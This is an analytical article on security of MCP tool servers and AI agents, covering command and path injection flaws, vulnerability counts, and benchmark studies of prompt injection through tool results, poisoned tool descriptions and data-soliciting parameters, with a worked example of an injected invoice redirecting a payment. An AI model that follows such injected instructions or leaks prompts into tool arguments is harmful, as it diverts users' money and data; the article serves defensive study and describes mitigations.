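Incomplete repairs are fairly common. Shi and colleagues examined repairs for 41 flaws in MCP servers and found that 4 were still exploitable afterwards, which is why they prefer the term "mitigation" to "fix". They propose protecting servers by rewriting tool descriptions, so they have an interest in showing that code repairs fall short, but the Markdownify case supports them.

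### SQL injection

The same mistake can affect databases. Programs query most databases in SQL, and if a server inserts an argument directly into the text of a query, the database may run part of that argument as SQL. It may then return or change records that the user has no right to see. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some MCP servers build queries this way from values the model has generated.

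Only 2 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected were SQL injections. One likely reason is that common database software makes it easy to send the query and the values separately. Another is that many database tools accept a whole query as their argument. These tools have no fixed query to inject into, and the agent can do whatever its database account allows.

### How common such flaws are

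Shi and colleagues collected 53 previously reported flaws in 45 MCP servers. In February 2026, they searched the US government's vulnerability database for "MCP" and judged that 35 of the 116 results concerned open-source MCP servers. They found 18 more valid cases in the security reports of 100 popular server projects on GitHub. Of the 53 flaws, 43 (81 percent) were taint-style, including 27 (51 percent) that were command injection. Forty (75 percent) take effect when the agent calls a tool, and the rest when the host registers the server's tools.

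He and colleagues searched the CVE database for records up to the same month and found 119. They removed duplicates, incomplete records and the many cases where "MCP" stands for something else, such as a computer chip component. This left 24 flaws, only 11 of them in servers. The others were in clients, which connect hosts to servers, and in software kits.

| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues: servers | He and colleagues: all MCP software | He and colleagues: servers only |
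| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command injection | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Forged requests | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code injection | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 53 | 24 | 11 |

The two studies agree that unchecked inputs are the main problem. He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 flaws they examined to insufficient input validation. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the government database republishes CVE records, so the two teams sorted largely the same records.

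The two teams also kept very different numbers of server flaws, 35 and 11, from a similar number of search results. He and colleagues had two reviewers check a sample of 30 excluded records and found no clear mistakes. But their list omits CVE-2025-5276, the Markdownify flaw, which had been public since May 2025 with a High rating. It probably omits other serious cases too.

The proportions are also uncertain. Command injection is by far the largest group in Shi and colleagues' study, at 51 percent, but it accounts for only 2 of the 11 server flaws in the other study. One of those 2 is the `git_diff` flaw, which the advisory classes as argument injection. Shi and colleagues have no separate category for argument injection, so their figure may include such cases.

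Both studies count only flaws that someone found and published. Servers that nobody has examined have no records, and standard scanning software finds an unescaped shell command more easily than a missing permission check. Taint-style flaws make up 81 percent of known flaws, but the figures can't show what share of servers has a taint-style flaw or is vulnerable in any way.

Only 5 percent of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues surveyed had running terminal commands as their main function, far below command injection's share of the flaws. The comparison is rough because the tools and the flaws come from different, though overlapping, sets of servers. Still, it suggests that many injection flaws are in tools like bytebot's file writer, which use a shell for some other job.

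#### A scan for unreported flaws

Sun and colleagues looked for unreported flaws. They collected 47,647 public GitHub repositories and kept 39,884 MCP servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. VIPER-MCP first searched the code for paths from a parameter to a sink. It then ran the suspicious servers with an agent based on GPT-5.4 and tried different prompts until one caused visible damage or the attempts ran out. A flaw counted only if the agent itself chose the tool, sent the harmful value and produced an observable effect.

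The scan confirmed 106 new flaws, or one for every 376 repositories, and 67 of them had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. This rate is best read as a minimum, because VIPER-MCP covered only command injection, path traversal and forged requests, and the count leaves out flaws that were already public or that the agent couldn't trigger.

Sun and colleagues tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged to be free of them. It raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7 percent. With only 130 servers in the flaw-free group, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 2 percent. The miss rate is more doubtful, because VIPER-MCP had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the 63 servers whose flaws other people had reported, or 16 percent. Two rival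 scanners missed 64 and 73 percent of the 130 vulnerable servers, but this comparison is biased towards VIPER-MCP for the same reason.

The count also gives every repository the same weight, so a flaw in an abandoned experiment counts as much as the one in bytebot. Sun and colleagues describe their example projects as actively maintained and widely adopted, but acknowledge that the projects have few GitHub stars, which they attribute to MCP being new. Stars are a crude measure of use, so the number of people at risk remains unknown.

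#### Severity and exploitation

He and colleagues rate 87.5 percent of their 24 flaws as Critical or High. They count all three flaws in the official git server as Critical, although the advisories rate each of them Medium, with scores between 6.3 and 6.5. Using the advisories' ratings for those three lowers the share to 75 percent. That is still high, but serious flaws are more likely to get a CVE record.

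The ratings depend on judgement. Under the latest scoring system, the Markdownify flaw scores 8.2 in its current record and 6.9 in an older copy in the government database. The difference comes from whether the leaked data counts as belonging to the vulnerable server or only to other systems. The advisory for `git_diff` counts the overwritten files as harm to other systems, which helps explain its Medium score.

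There is little evidence that attackers have used these flaws. The day after the advisories for the `git_diff` flaw and the missing repository check came out, CISA listed no known exploitation of either. For the Markdownify flaw, it listed only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works. But attacks on a single user's agent could easily go unreported, because the harmful tool call would look like an ordinary one.

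According to Shi and colleagues, repairs took an average of 37 days from the earliest public report of a flaw, and the flaws still unrepaired when the study ended had been public for an average of 92 days. These figures exclude any time between a private report and publication, such as the months that passed before the `git_diff` fix.

### What the model adds to an old class of bug

Command injection and path traversal are much older than language models. He et al. observe that none of the six flaws they studied closely required a new attack technique, and that an attacker can exploit flaws in a server without any model. The second point is true if the attacker can connect to the server, because anyone who can send it a message can fill in the arguments directly.

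Many tool servers run on the user's own computer and communicate only with the host, over a local channel that nobody can reach from the internet. In ordinary software, a flaw behind such a channel would be minor, because an attacker would already need access to the machine to exploit it. Snyk argues that prompt injection removes this protection, because the model delivers the attacker's value to the server. Porat made the same point about the git server in a report that Cyata shared with The Hacker News (2026), saying that a malicious project description or web page could be enough to exploit it without direct access to the victim's system.

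Strangers can thus use natural language to reach code whose developer may never have expected input from them. The developer of a web form knows that anyone can type anything into it, whereas a tool server receives calls from the user's own agent, with arguments of the right type under the names that the server's developer chose. That developer can easily trust these values and assume that a model will send a branch name when a tool requires one. Wang and colleagues suggest that some developers also leave out checks for the sake of flexibility or speed.

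Sending values as JSON doesn't make them any safer. JSON encodes special characters so that they can't break the structure of the message, and the server decodes them on arrival. A string that would be dangerous in a shell command therefore reaches the handler exactly as the model wrote it, and checking that the JSON is valid won't detect it.

The model also can't be relied on to recognise a dangerous value, because it has no access to the server's code. In bytebot's case, it has no information showing that the path will end up in a shell. Tool descriptions could include warnings, but they seldom do. Shi and colleagues found security restrictions or advice in only 7 percent of the tool descriptions they collected, and in under 2 percent of the parameter descriptions.

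The model can also obstruct an attack. A flawed web form generally reacts the same way each time it receives a given value, but an agent may choose a different tool, or rewrite or refuse an argument that looks malicious. Bytebot offers 16 tools with overlapping functions, and Sun and colleagues had to build a system that repeatedly revised its prompts, partly to overcome these obstacles. This protection is weakest against values that look normal. A path to the payroll repository contains no suspicious characters, and an authorised user might ask for the same comparison.

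## How prompt injection reaches the arguments of a call

If the agent's account has permission to open the payroll repository, an attacker can do harm just by getting the repository's path into a call, even if the git server has no flaw. Prompt injection does this by making the model write the harmful value.

### Adding a call or changing an argument

*CounterSteer* (2026) ranks the attacker's aims by severity. The most severe is a tool hijack, in which the attacker chooses both the tool the model calls and the content the model passes to it. In parameter manipulation, the model calls the tool that the user's task needs, but puts the attacker's content in one of its arguments. Injected text may also leak into a legitimate call that the attacker wasn't targeting, which the paper records as contamination but doesn't count as a successful attack. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026),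 an injection can also change how the model interprets the results of earlier calls.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay an invoice from her web designer. The agent opens the invoice with a file tool and then calls `send_payment`, which takes an eight-digit account number, an amount and a reference:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "account": "40317755",
    "amount": 1200,
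    "reference": "INV-207"
  }
}
```

Someone who can alter the invoice before it reaches Ana could plant an instruction in it. The outcome depends on what the instruction says:

| Outcome | Account | Amount | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payment Ana wanted | 40317755 | 1200 | INV-207 |
| Changed recipient | 58820146 | 1200 | INV-207 |
| Changed amount | 40317755 | 12000 | INV-207 |
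| Added call, after the payment Ana wanted | 58820146 | 900 | INV-208 |

All these calls are schema-valid. The attacker's account number has eight digits, so it would pass a schema pattern that could reject a seven-digit number, and the bank accepts it too because it belongs to a real account. An upper limit on `amount` might stop the payment of 12,000, but it wouldn't affect the changed recipient.

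The added call is easier to notice than a changed recipient, because Ana asked for one payment and the log lists two. If only the recipient changes, the log lists a single payment with the right amount and payment reference. A benchmark would catch the wrong account by comparing it with the reference call, but in ordinary use nobody has written a reference call.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers on attacks and defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. In their example, an injection may replace a call that checks a balance with one that transfers money, or it may keep the same tool and change the account number. They consider the changed argument particularly insidious because it often gets past defences that check only which action the agent takes.

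In Ana's case, the agent is supposed to take the account number from the invoice, so the attacker may only need to replace that number, without adding any instruction. An agent that copies every value accurately would then pay the attacker, as would a careful human clerk who had no other record of the designer's account. Wang and colleagues' survey found that existing benchmarks seldom test this situation. The user's request in these benchmarks usually specifies the whole task, so the agent doesn't have to rely on something it reads to decide what to do next. Most published success rates are therefore better evidence about attacks that add calls than about a case like Ana's.

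### How researchers count a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted ÷ all trials with an attack

As with call precision, the result depends on the scoring method. Of the five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues' survey compares, two inspect the state of the simulated environment after the run, one checks the function call, one searches for a string, and one uses a language model as a judge.

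Benchmarks often test for a successful attack the same way they test for a correct call, by matching arguments against a reference value. For an attack, the reference is the value the attacker wants. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave each attack a target string, such as an email address, a file path or a card number, and counted the attack as successful if the string appeared in an argument of any tool that takes an action. A precision benchmark would compare the account number in Ana's payment with 40317755, and an attack benchmark would compare it with the attacker's 58820146, so the hijacked call fails the first test and passes the second. A payment to a third account fails both, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the agent's calls were correct.

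The method also has the weaknesses of argument matching. Wang and colleagues warn that strict checks can miss an attack that succeeds in substance but doesn't produce the expected string or state. Rashidi's rule can also count a failed attack as a success, because web search is one of the action tools and a search for the attacker's email address would count as much as a message sent to it. The agent never produced a target string in the 20 trials without an attack, so chance matches are unlikely to have affected the results.

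### Instructions in the material an agent reads

*AgentDojo* (2024) became a standard test of this route. It started with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings, which cover office work, banking, travel and team chat. Each test pairs a task from the user, such as summarising unread emails, with a task from the attacker, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text is placed where untrusted text would naturally occur, for example in the body of an email. After the run, a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending a message or moving money. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, to test whether it can do them at all.

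More recent tests show that the problem persists in newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met a set of criteria for concealing it. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

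The 0.5 percent success rate is per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and repeat what works. The competitors could also see the whole conversation, an advantage that many attackers lack.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models, reports higher rates. A language-model judge classified 19.6 percent of the attacked runs as compromised, and a fixed rule classified 15.4 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the competition's, which include every failed attempt by hundreds of people and count an attack as successful only if it was concealed. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5 percent of the user's tasks without an attack and 62.6 percent with one, so an injection can spoil the user's work even if the attacker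 gains nothing.

Developers have begun to include such tests in their reports on new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. Its scenarios involve leaked or destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments. Six rounds had taken place by August 2026, and the competition with 464 participants was probably one of the early rounds.

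The risk is greatest for agents that can run code. The AI Now Institute reported in July 2026 that text in an untrusted software project could lead popular coding agents to run an attacker's program during a security review of that project.

#### Where in the task the instruction appears

An injected instruction can affect a call only if the model reads it before the task ends. Rashidi tested this with 20 office tasks, each of which needed three tools in a fixed order. An instruction appeared in the result of one tool, and the agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, could use up to five turns. Attack success fell from 60 percent when the instruction was in the first result to 0 percent when it was assigned to the fourth:

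| Position of the instruction | Attack succeeded | Agent finished too early to reach it | Agent went far enough but didn't comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First tool call | 12 of 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 13 | 3 |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 13 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 19 | 1 |

Most of the fall occurred because the agent had usually finished before it reached the instruction, so it is not good evidence that agents become more resistant as they work. The tasks needed only three tools, so a fourth call wasn't part of the normal sequence, and the zeros at the end mainly reflect how short the tasks were.

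Among the trials where the agent went far enough to reach the injected instruction, 12 of 18 attacks succeeded at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These numbers are too small to show whether the agent's resistance changed with position. Rashidi inferred from the number of steps whether the agent had reached the instruction, but in at least one trial the agent called the tools in an unexpected order.

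GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 0 percent at every position, partly because the model resisted and partly because it was reluctant to call tools. The paper is also inconsistent about whether limiting the agent's turns matters. According to its text, success was stable under limits of three, five and seven turns, but its summary chart shows 10 percent with three turns and 65 percent with five or seven. The results support only a modest conclusion, that on short tasks an attacker does best by controlling something the agent reads early. Long tasks give the agent many more chances to reach a later instruction.

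### Instructions in a tool's own description

Tool poisoning puts the attacker's text in the context from the start, so it can influence the choice of tool and every argument the model writes, even if the agent reads nothing malicious during the task. The attacker has to persuade someone to install the poisoned tool or alter a description that the host already loads.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested MCP agents on the assumption that the user has connected a malicious server. They created 405 attack tools by changing the names, descriptions, parameters or results of 304 working tools from a public platform. They combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker tasks, such as ending a running program or altering a stored file, to make 2,000 test cases. The tools actually run, and the scorer checks the agent's workspace afterwards to see whether the attacker's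 task succeeded.

The benchmark has 12 types of attack. Seven combine several methods, and the other five had these average success rates across ten models:

| Attack | How it works | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope parameter | The tool has a parameter for information it doesn't need | 76.5% |
| User impersonation | A tool's result poses as a new message from the user | 45.7% |
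| False error | A tool's result claims that the agent must do something else first | 39.2% |
| Poisoned description | The tool's description contains the attacker's instruction | 20.2% |
| Retrieval injection | An honest tool fetches a document that contains the instruction | 20.0% |

The average for poisoned descriptions combines very different rates, including 0 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, 49 percent for GPT-5 and 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The retrieval injection row is the least reliable, because every model's rate is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests only about 20 cases per model.

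Some of the combined attacks use a tool with a name very similar to a legitimate one's. The agent may then fill in every argument correctly but send them all to the wrong program. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme version with WebMCP, a new protocol that lets websites offer tools to agents. A malicious script on the page registered its own tool under the expected name before the real tool could. All three models called the attacker's tool every time because it was the only one listed under that name, and a syntax-tree check would mark the call as fully correct.

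Lee and colleagues also kept the legitimate tools and added a malicious one, whose description presented it as a routine step. The agents called it and sent it data in 59 percent of runs on average, and they still completed 81 percent of the users' tasks. A user who checks only whether the email was sent would have no reason to suspect anything.

A separate experiment changed one field of the malicious tool at a time, while its name suggested a routine business function. A persuasive description alone led GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to call the tool in every run and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80 percent. Wording hidden in the schema's parameter descriptions had no effect on the first two models but worked every time on Gemini. The read-only label, which MCP hosts should treat as an untrusted hint, worked in 87 percent of runs on average. However, the same label worked in only 6 percent on average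 in another test in the paper, where the tool had a different name and a more cautious description. The name probably accounts for much of the higher success rate, and an attacker couldn't rely on the label alone.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned descriptions can change a call's arguments while looking like ordinary documentation to both people and filters.

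#### The same text in two places

The two routes are hard to compare when each study writes its own attacks. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, avoided this problem by placing identical text either in a tool's result or in the same tool's description. They tested 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings, changing only the text's location.

On average, the attack succeeded in 37.5 percent of cases when the injected text was in a result and 31.5 percent when it was in a description, but the gap was much larger for some models. Gemini 3 Flash complied in 8.8 percent of cases through results and 74.6 percent through descriptions, while GPT-4.1 complied in 54.9 percent through results and 6.8 percent through descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that looked safer by one route looked less safe by the other.

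The study used one main type of attack text, and another might produce a different order. Still, the result shows that an attack's success rate depends on both the model and the route. A company that chose GPT-5.4 for its 0 percent rate through tool results would overlook its rate of 18 to 40 percent through descriptions, depending on the setting.

### Parameters that solicit data

In the payment example, the attacker wants to put a particular value into the call. An attacker who runs the tool can instead use a call to extract information, because the schema specifies what the model must supply and those values go to the tool's server.

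In MCP Security Bench, one attack adds an out-of-scope parameter to a tool that looks up details of national parks. The parameter, `llm_model_name`, is for the name of the language model that runs the agent. The lookup doesn't need this information, but most of the models tested supplied it, and GPT-5 did so in almost 99 percent of cases.

A schema check can't help here, because the attacker controls the schema. If the schema lists the extra parameter as required, the check rejects a call that safely omits it and accepts one that leaks the information. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence and found that blocking the extra argument could make the whole call fail, and the user's task with it.

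The 76.5 percent figure shows that models tend to fill in whatever parameters they find, which is necessary for a serious leak. It doesn't establish how often one would occur, because a model's name is not much of a secret, and an agent that readily gives it away might still refuse to send a password.

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that target more sensitive information. They created malicious tools whose names and descriptions make it seem that the tool needs the user's prompt, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools to work properly. A tool server normally receives only the arguments of a call, so the attack works only if the model selects the tool and copies the information into those arguments.

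They measured the two steps separately. The first is the share of test users whose agent selected the malicious tool. The second compares the arguments with the real information, where 1 means a perfect copy. For the list of tools, the second measure is recall, the share of the user's real tools that the argument named:

| Model running the agent | Prompt: selected, similarity | Conversation: selected, similarity | Tool list: selected, recall |
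| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 92%, 0.99 | 89%, 0.85 | 86%, 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60%, 0.98 | 65%, 0.90 | 56%, 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81%, 0.91 | 65%, 0.94 | 66%, 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71%, 0.95 | 67%, 0.91 | 85%, 0.84 |

The researchers developed the tools against Qwen-3-8B, so its selection rates are the least surprising. The other rows show that the attack also works on models from a different company. Recall and similarity measure accuracy, as they do in a benchmark for tool calls, but here a high score benefits the attacker, because an agent that copied the conversation less accurately would leak less of it.

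Some tools have a good reason to receive the user's prompt, as a search tool does, so copying the prompt into a call is not always a leak in the ordinary sense. Sending a tool the list of installed tools is more clearly a leak, because hardly any task requires a tool to have that list.

The attack was weaker against a product in actual use. Jia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a choice of 20 tools, including a malicious one aimed at the agent's stored memory. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the arguments were fairly close to the original, with a similarity of 0.77. The researchers had developed the attack on simulated users with three to five benign tools each, and a separate test found it less effective as the number of benign tools grew. The larger number of tools may therefore explain part of the drop, but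 the model and product also differed. A rate of 22 percent would still be serious for anyone who had installed such a tool, because an agent may face the same choice many times a day.

### Are models that use tools well easier to exploit?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from MCP Security Bench that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. Six of their ten models illustrate the pattern and its main exception:

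| Model | User tasks completed under attack | Average attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% |

The two columns are strongly correlated across these ten models, with a coefficient of about 0.81. Without GPT-5, the correlation rises to 0.94. GPT-5 completed the second-largest share of tasks but had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model.

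Part of the association follows from how the test works, because the attacker's task also requires tool calls. A model that can't use tools properly fails at that task as well as the user's. In ContextLeak, Llama-3-8B was safer than Qwen-3.5-9B mainly because it was worse at using tools. It chose the right tool in 18 percent of ordinary requests and the malicious one in 43 percent of the attacks on users' prompts. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the figures were 58 and 82 percent.

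A fairer comparison would account for whether the model can do the attacker's task. AgentDojo collects the necessary data by also giving those tasks to the agent as user requests. Suppose one model completes 40 percent of them when the user asks and 20 percent when an attacker asks, while another completes 90 percent and 27 percent. The second has the higher attack success rate, but it resists 70 percent of the attacks it could carry out, compared with 50 percent for the first. MCP Security Bench's rates don't include this correction.

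The average also depends on which attacks a benchmark contains. GPT-5 followed fake user messages in 0.3 percent of cases and false errors in 1.3 percent, while GPT-4o-mini followed them in 92 and 65 percent. But GPT-5 followed poisoned descriptions in 49 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 would therefore look safer on a benchmark with more fake messages and less safe on one with more poisoned descriptions.

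Sakib and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models show a similar split. These are averages over AgentDojo's four settings:

| Model | Text in a tool's result | Text in a tool's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

GPT-5.4 is the most capable of the four models and by far the most resistant to instructions in tool results, but it has the highest attack success rate when the instructions are in tool descriptions. A likely explanation is that OpenAI trained it to distrust what tools return, but it still treats a tool's description as guidance on how to do its job. Sakib and colleagues didn't test this explanation. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned to recognise its style of attack, and new attacks might succeed more than 0 percent of the time.

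Other recent studies give mixed evidence on whether newer and more capable models are more vulnerable. Jia and colleagues report that such models tended to be more exposed to ContextLeak, and GPT-5.1 selected the malicious tools more often than GPT-4.1. But the smaller GPT-5-mini selected them more often than GPT-5.1 when the target was the prompt, and less often when it was the list of tools. In *INFUSE*, the rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano's low rate fits the claim that more capable models are more exposed, but the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 does not. INFUSE also gives 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this isn't evidence of resistance because a cost limit cut those runs short.

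Lee and colleagues found that their description attack succeeded on average 74 percent of the time against two older models and 59 percent against three newer ones. The groups differ in makeup, since only the newer one includes a Gemini model. Of the two model families in both groups, only Claude improved, with the attack's success rate falling from 75 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate rose slightly for GPT, from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

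That fits the conclusion of *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the study of the public competition, that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. Attacks that worked on the most robust models succeeded in 44 to 81 percent of transfers to other models, while attacks that worked on weak models seldom succeeded against strong ones. Robust models still had weaknesses, but people had to work harder to find them.

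The claim is therefore right about very weak models, which are hard to exploit because they can do so little. Among models that can all carry out the attacker's task, being better at tool calls doesn't by itself make a model easier or harder to hijack. Out-of-scope parameters may be an exception, because the attack relies on the model supplying a suitable value for every parameter in the schema, which is what tool-call benchmarks reward.

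## Checking the form and meaning of an argument

The payment to the attacker's account matched the schema, and the bank had no reason to reject it. Many other harmful arguments are easier to stop. A schema can exclude some by their form, and a tool server can exclude more by checking what a value refers to before acting on it.

### Tightening a schema

The schema for `git_diff` accepts any string as `target`. A developer could narrow it with a pattern:

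```json
"target": {
  "type": "string",
  "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9_][A-Za-z0-9_./-]*$"
}
```

This pattern accepts `main`, `release/2.1` and commit identifiers. It rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, so it would have stopped the argument injection in the old git server. But it also rejects `HEAD~1`, git's name for the commit before the current one, which Ana could reasonably ask for.

The symbols `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the string. If the developer leaves them out, JSON Schema accepts any string that contains a match, so the pattern `main` would also accept `not-main-either`. An `enum` avoids this problem, but it doesn't suit a branch name because programmers often create new branches.

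Forbidding extra parameters matters even when the server would ignore them. If the model adds an invented `author` parameter to `git_log`, a server that ignores it lists everybody's commits, and Ana may think one person wrote them all. For a tool with no parameters, the Model Context Protocol recommends a schema that accepts only an empty object.

A schema has no effect unless a program enforces it. The official git server's handler takes `target` directly from the incoming message, as the code at Glama shows, so the software that receives the message has to check the type first. A gateway can also check some parameters. MCP lets a server mark a parameter so that the host copies its value into a web header, which network equipment can inspect without parsing the whole message. This works only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, and developers shouldn't use it for passwords because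 any equipment on the route can read the header. The server must then act on the same value the gateway inspected, as the Go flaw showed.

### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

A schema check rejects a bad call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing it at all.

The serving software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can follow which. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as usual, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. Before the software turns these scores into probabilities, it uses the grammar to find the tokens that could continue a valid call. It sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. This is called masking. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to 1:

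New probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose the model is calling `git_log` and has just written `"max_count":`. The schema requires a whole number. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quotation mark, which would start "five" | 60% | 0% |
| `5` | 30% | 83% |
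| `1` | 6% | 17% |
| `n`, which would start `null` | 4% | 0% |

The model would probably have written "five", which breaks the schema, but the mask makes it likely to write 5 instead. The software repeats the process for each token, and the model can't end the call until it has supplied every required parameter and closed every bracket.

The mask doesn't change how likely 5 is relative to 1. The ratio is five to one before and after masking, so if the model had misread Ana's request and given 1 the higher probability, the mask would have preserved that mistake.

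### What strict modes guarantee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer a setting that holds tool calls to the developer's schema. In late 2025, their documentation described these guarantees:

| Provider | Setting | Guarantee | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | `strict` on a tool | Arguments follow the schema | The schema must require every parameter and forbid extra ones; an optional parameter has to accept `null` |
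| Anthropic | `strict` on a tool | The tool's name and arguments follow the schema | The setting doesn't enforce number ranges or text lengths |
| Google | `ANY` or `VALIDATED` mode | Calls follow the schema | `ANY` makes the model call a tool even if none is needed |

Providers change these settings often, so some of the restrictions may no longer apply. OpenAI and Anthropic also made exceptions for refusals and for output that reaches the length limit, so a host still has to handle incomplete calls.

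Because of Anthropic's restriction, strict mode would have let the model write 12,000 for Ana's payment even if the developer had set an upper limit on `amount` in the schema. The server would have had to enforce the limit.

None of these settings guarantees that a value is true, and OpenAI warned developers that the values could still be wrong. Strict mode can replace a visible error with a silent one. When Ana asked what had changed since the last release, the model didn't have the release's name. Without a mask, it might have left out `target`, and the schema check would have caught the omission. The model can still output a question for Ana before it starts a call, but once it has started, the mask forces it to put some string in `target`, and a guess such as `v2.0` would satisfy the schema. A schema that accepts `null` lets the model leave the value unspecified.

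An `enum` can have a similar effect. If the list contains only `production` and `staging` and the model would otherwise write `main`, the mask forces it to choose one of those two, although rejecting the call would be safer.

The guarantee can also help an attacker who writes the schema. If a malicious schema requires an extra parameter, like the one for the model's name in MCP Security Bench, a model in strict mode can't call the tool without filling it in. To withhold the real value, the model has to avoid the call or supply a false value.

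### The repaired git server, line by line

The tool server has information that a schema lacks. The git server, for example, can look in Ana's repository to find out whether a branch exists. This is the repaired `git_diff` function, without its comments and with a shorter error message:

```python
1  def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
2      if target.startswith("-"):
3          raise BadName("target cannot start with '-'")
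4      repo.rev_parse(target)
5      return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

- Line 1 receives the opened repository, the model's `target` and the optional number of unchanged lines.
- Lines 2 and 3 stop the function with an error if `target` starts with a hyphen.
- Line 4 asks git to find a version with that name. If there is none, this line also causes an error, and the function never reaches the comparison.
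- Line 5 runs the comparison without a shell. The number of lines is attached to the option `--unified=`, so it can't become a separate option.

The hyphen check catches options that line 4 could let through. Line 4 normally rejects an option because no version has that name. But according to a comment in the original code, someone could tamper with the repository's files to create a branch whose name starts with a hyphen. Line 4 would find that branch, and git would then interpret the name as an option in line 5. Line 4 is also useful because git accepts file names in this position. Without line 4, `config.py` could produce a comparison of that one file.

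The function could be slightly stricter. Line 4 finds the exact commit but discards the result, and line 5 gives git the model's original text to interpret again. If the function passed the commit's identifier instead, the comparison command would never contain the model's text.

Glama's *git_checkout* shows the same two checks in the tool for switching branches, and GitLab lists 2025.12.18 as the first version with the repair. The repair doesn't protect other git servers. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85626*, version 2.15.1 of `git-mcp-server`, a separate project, lacked the hyphen check in its tools for showing logs, comparisons and commits.

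### Keeping data separate from options, file paths and queries

*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives more general advice. A server should pass values to other programs without a shell and put the marker `--` before any value that came from outside. Most command-line programs treat everything after this marker as data, even if it starts with a hyphen.

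Git is an exception because it uses `--` to separate versions from file names, so `git diff -- main` looks for a file called `main`. Git marks the end of the options with `--end-of-options`, which its manual recommends when a program verifies a name from an untrusted source.

#### File paths

A server that limits an agent to one folder must work out where a path leads before deciding whether to allow it. Suppose the permitted folder is `/home/ana/shop`. If the server only checks that a path starts with those characters, it will also accept `/home/ana/shop-payroll`. Classic path traversal would pass this check too. A symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location, can also make a harmless-looking path lead outside the folder.

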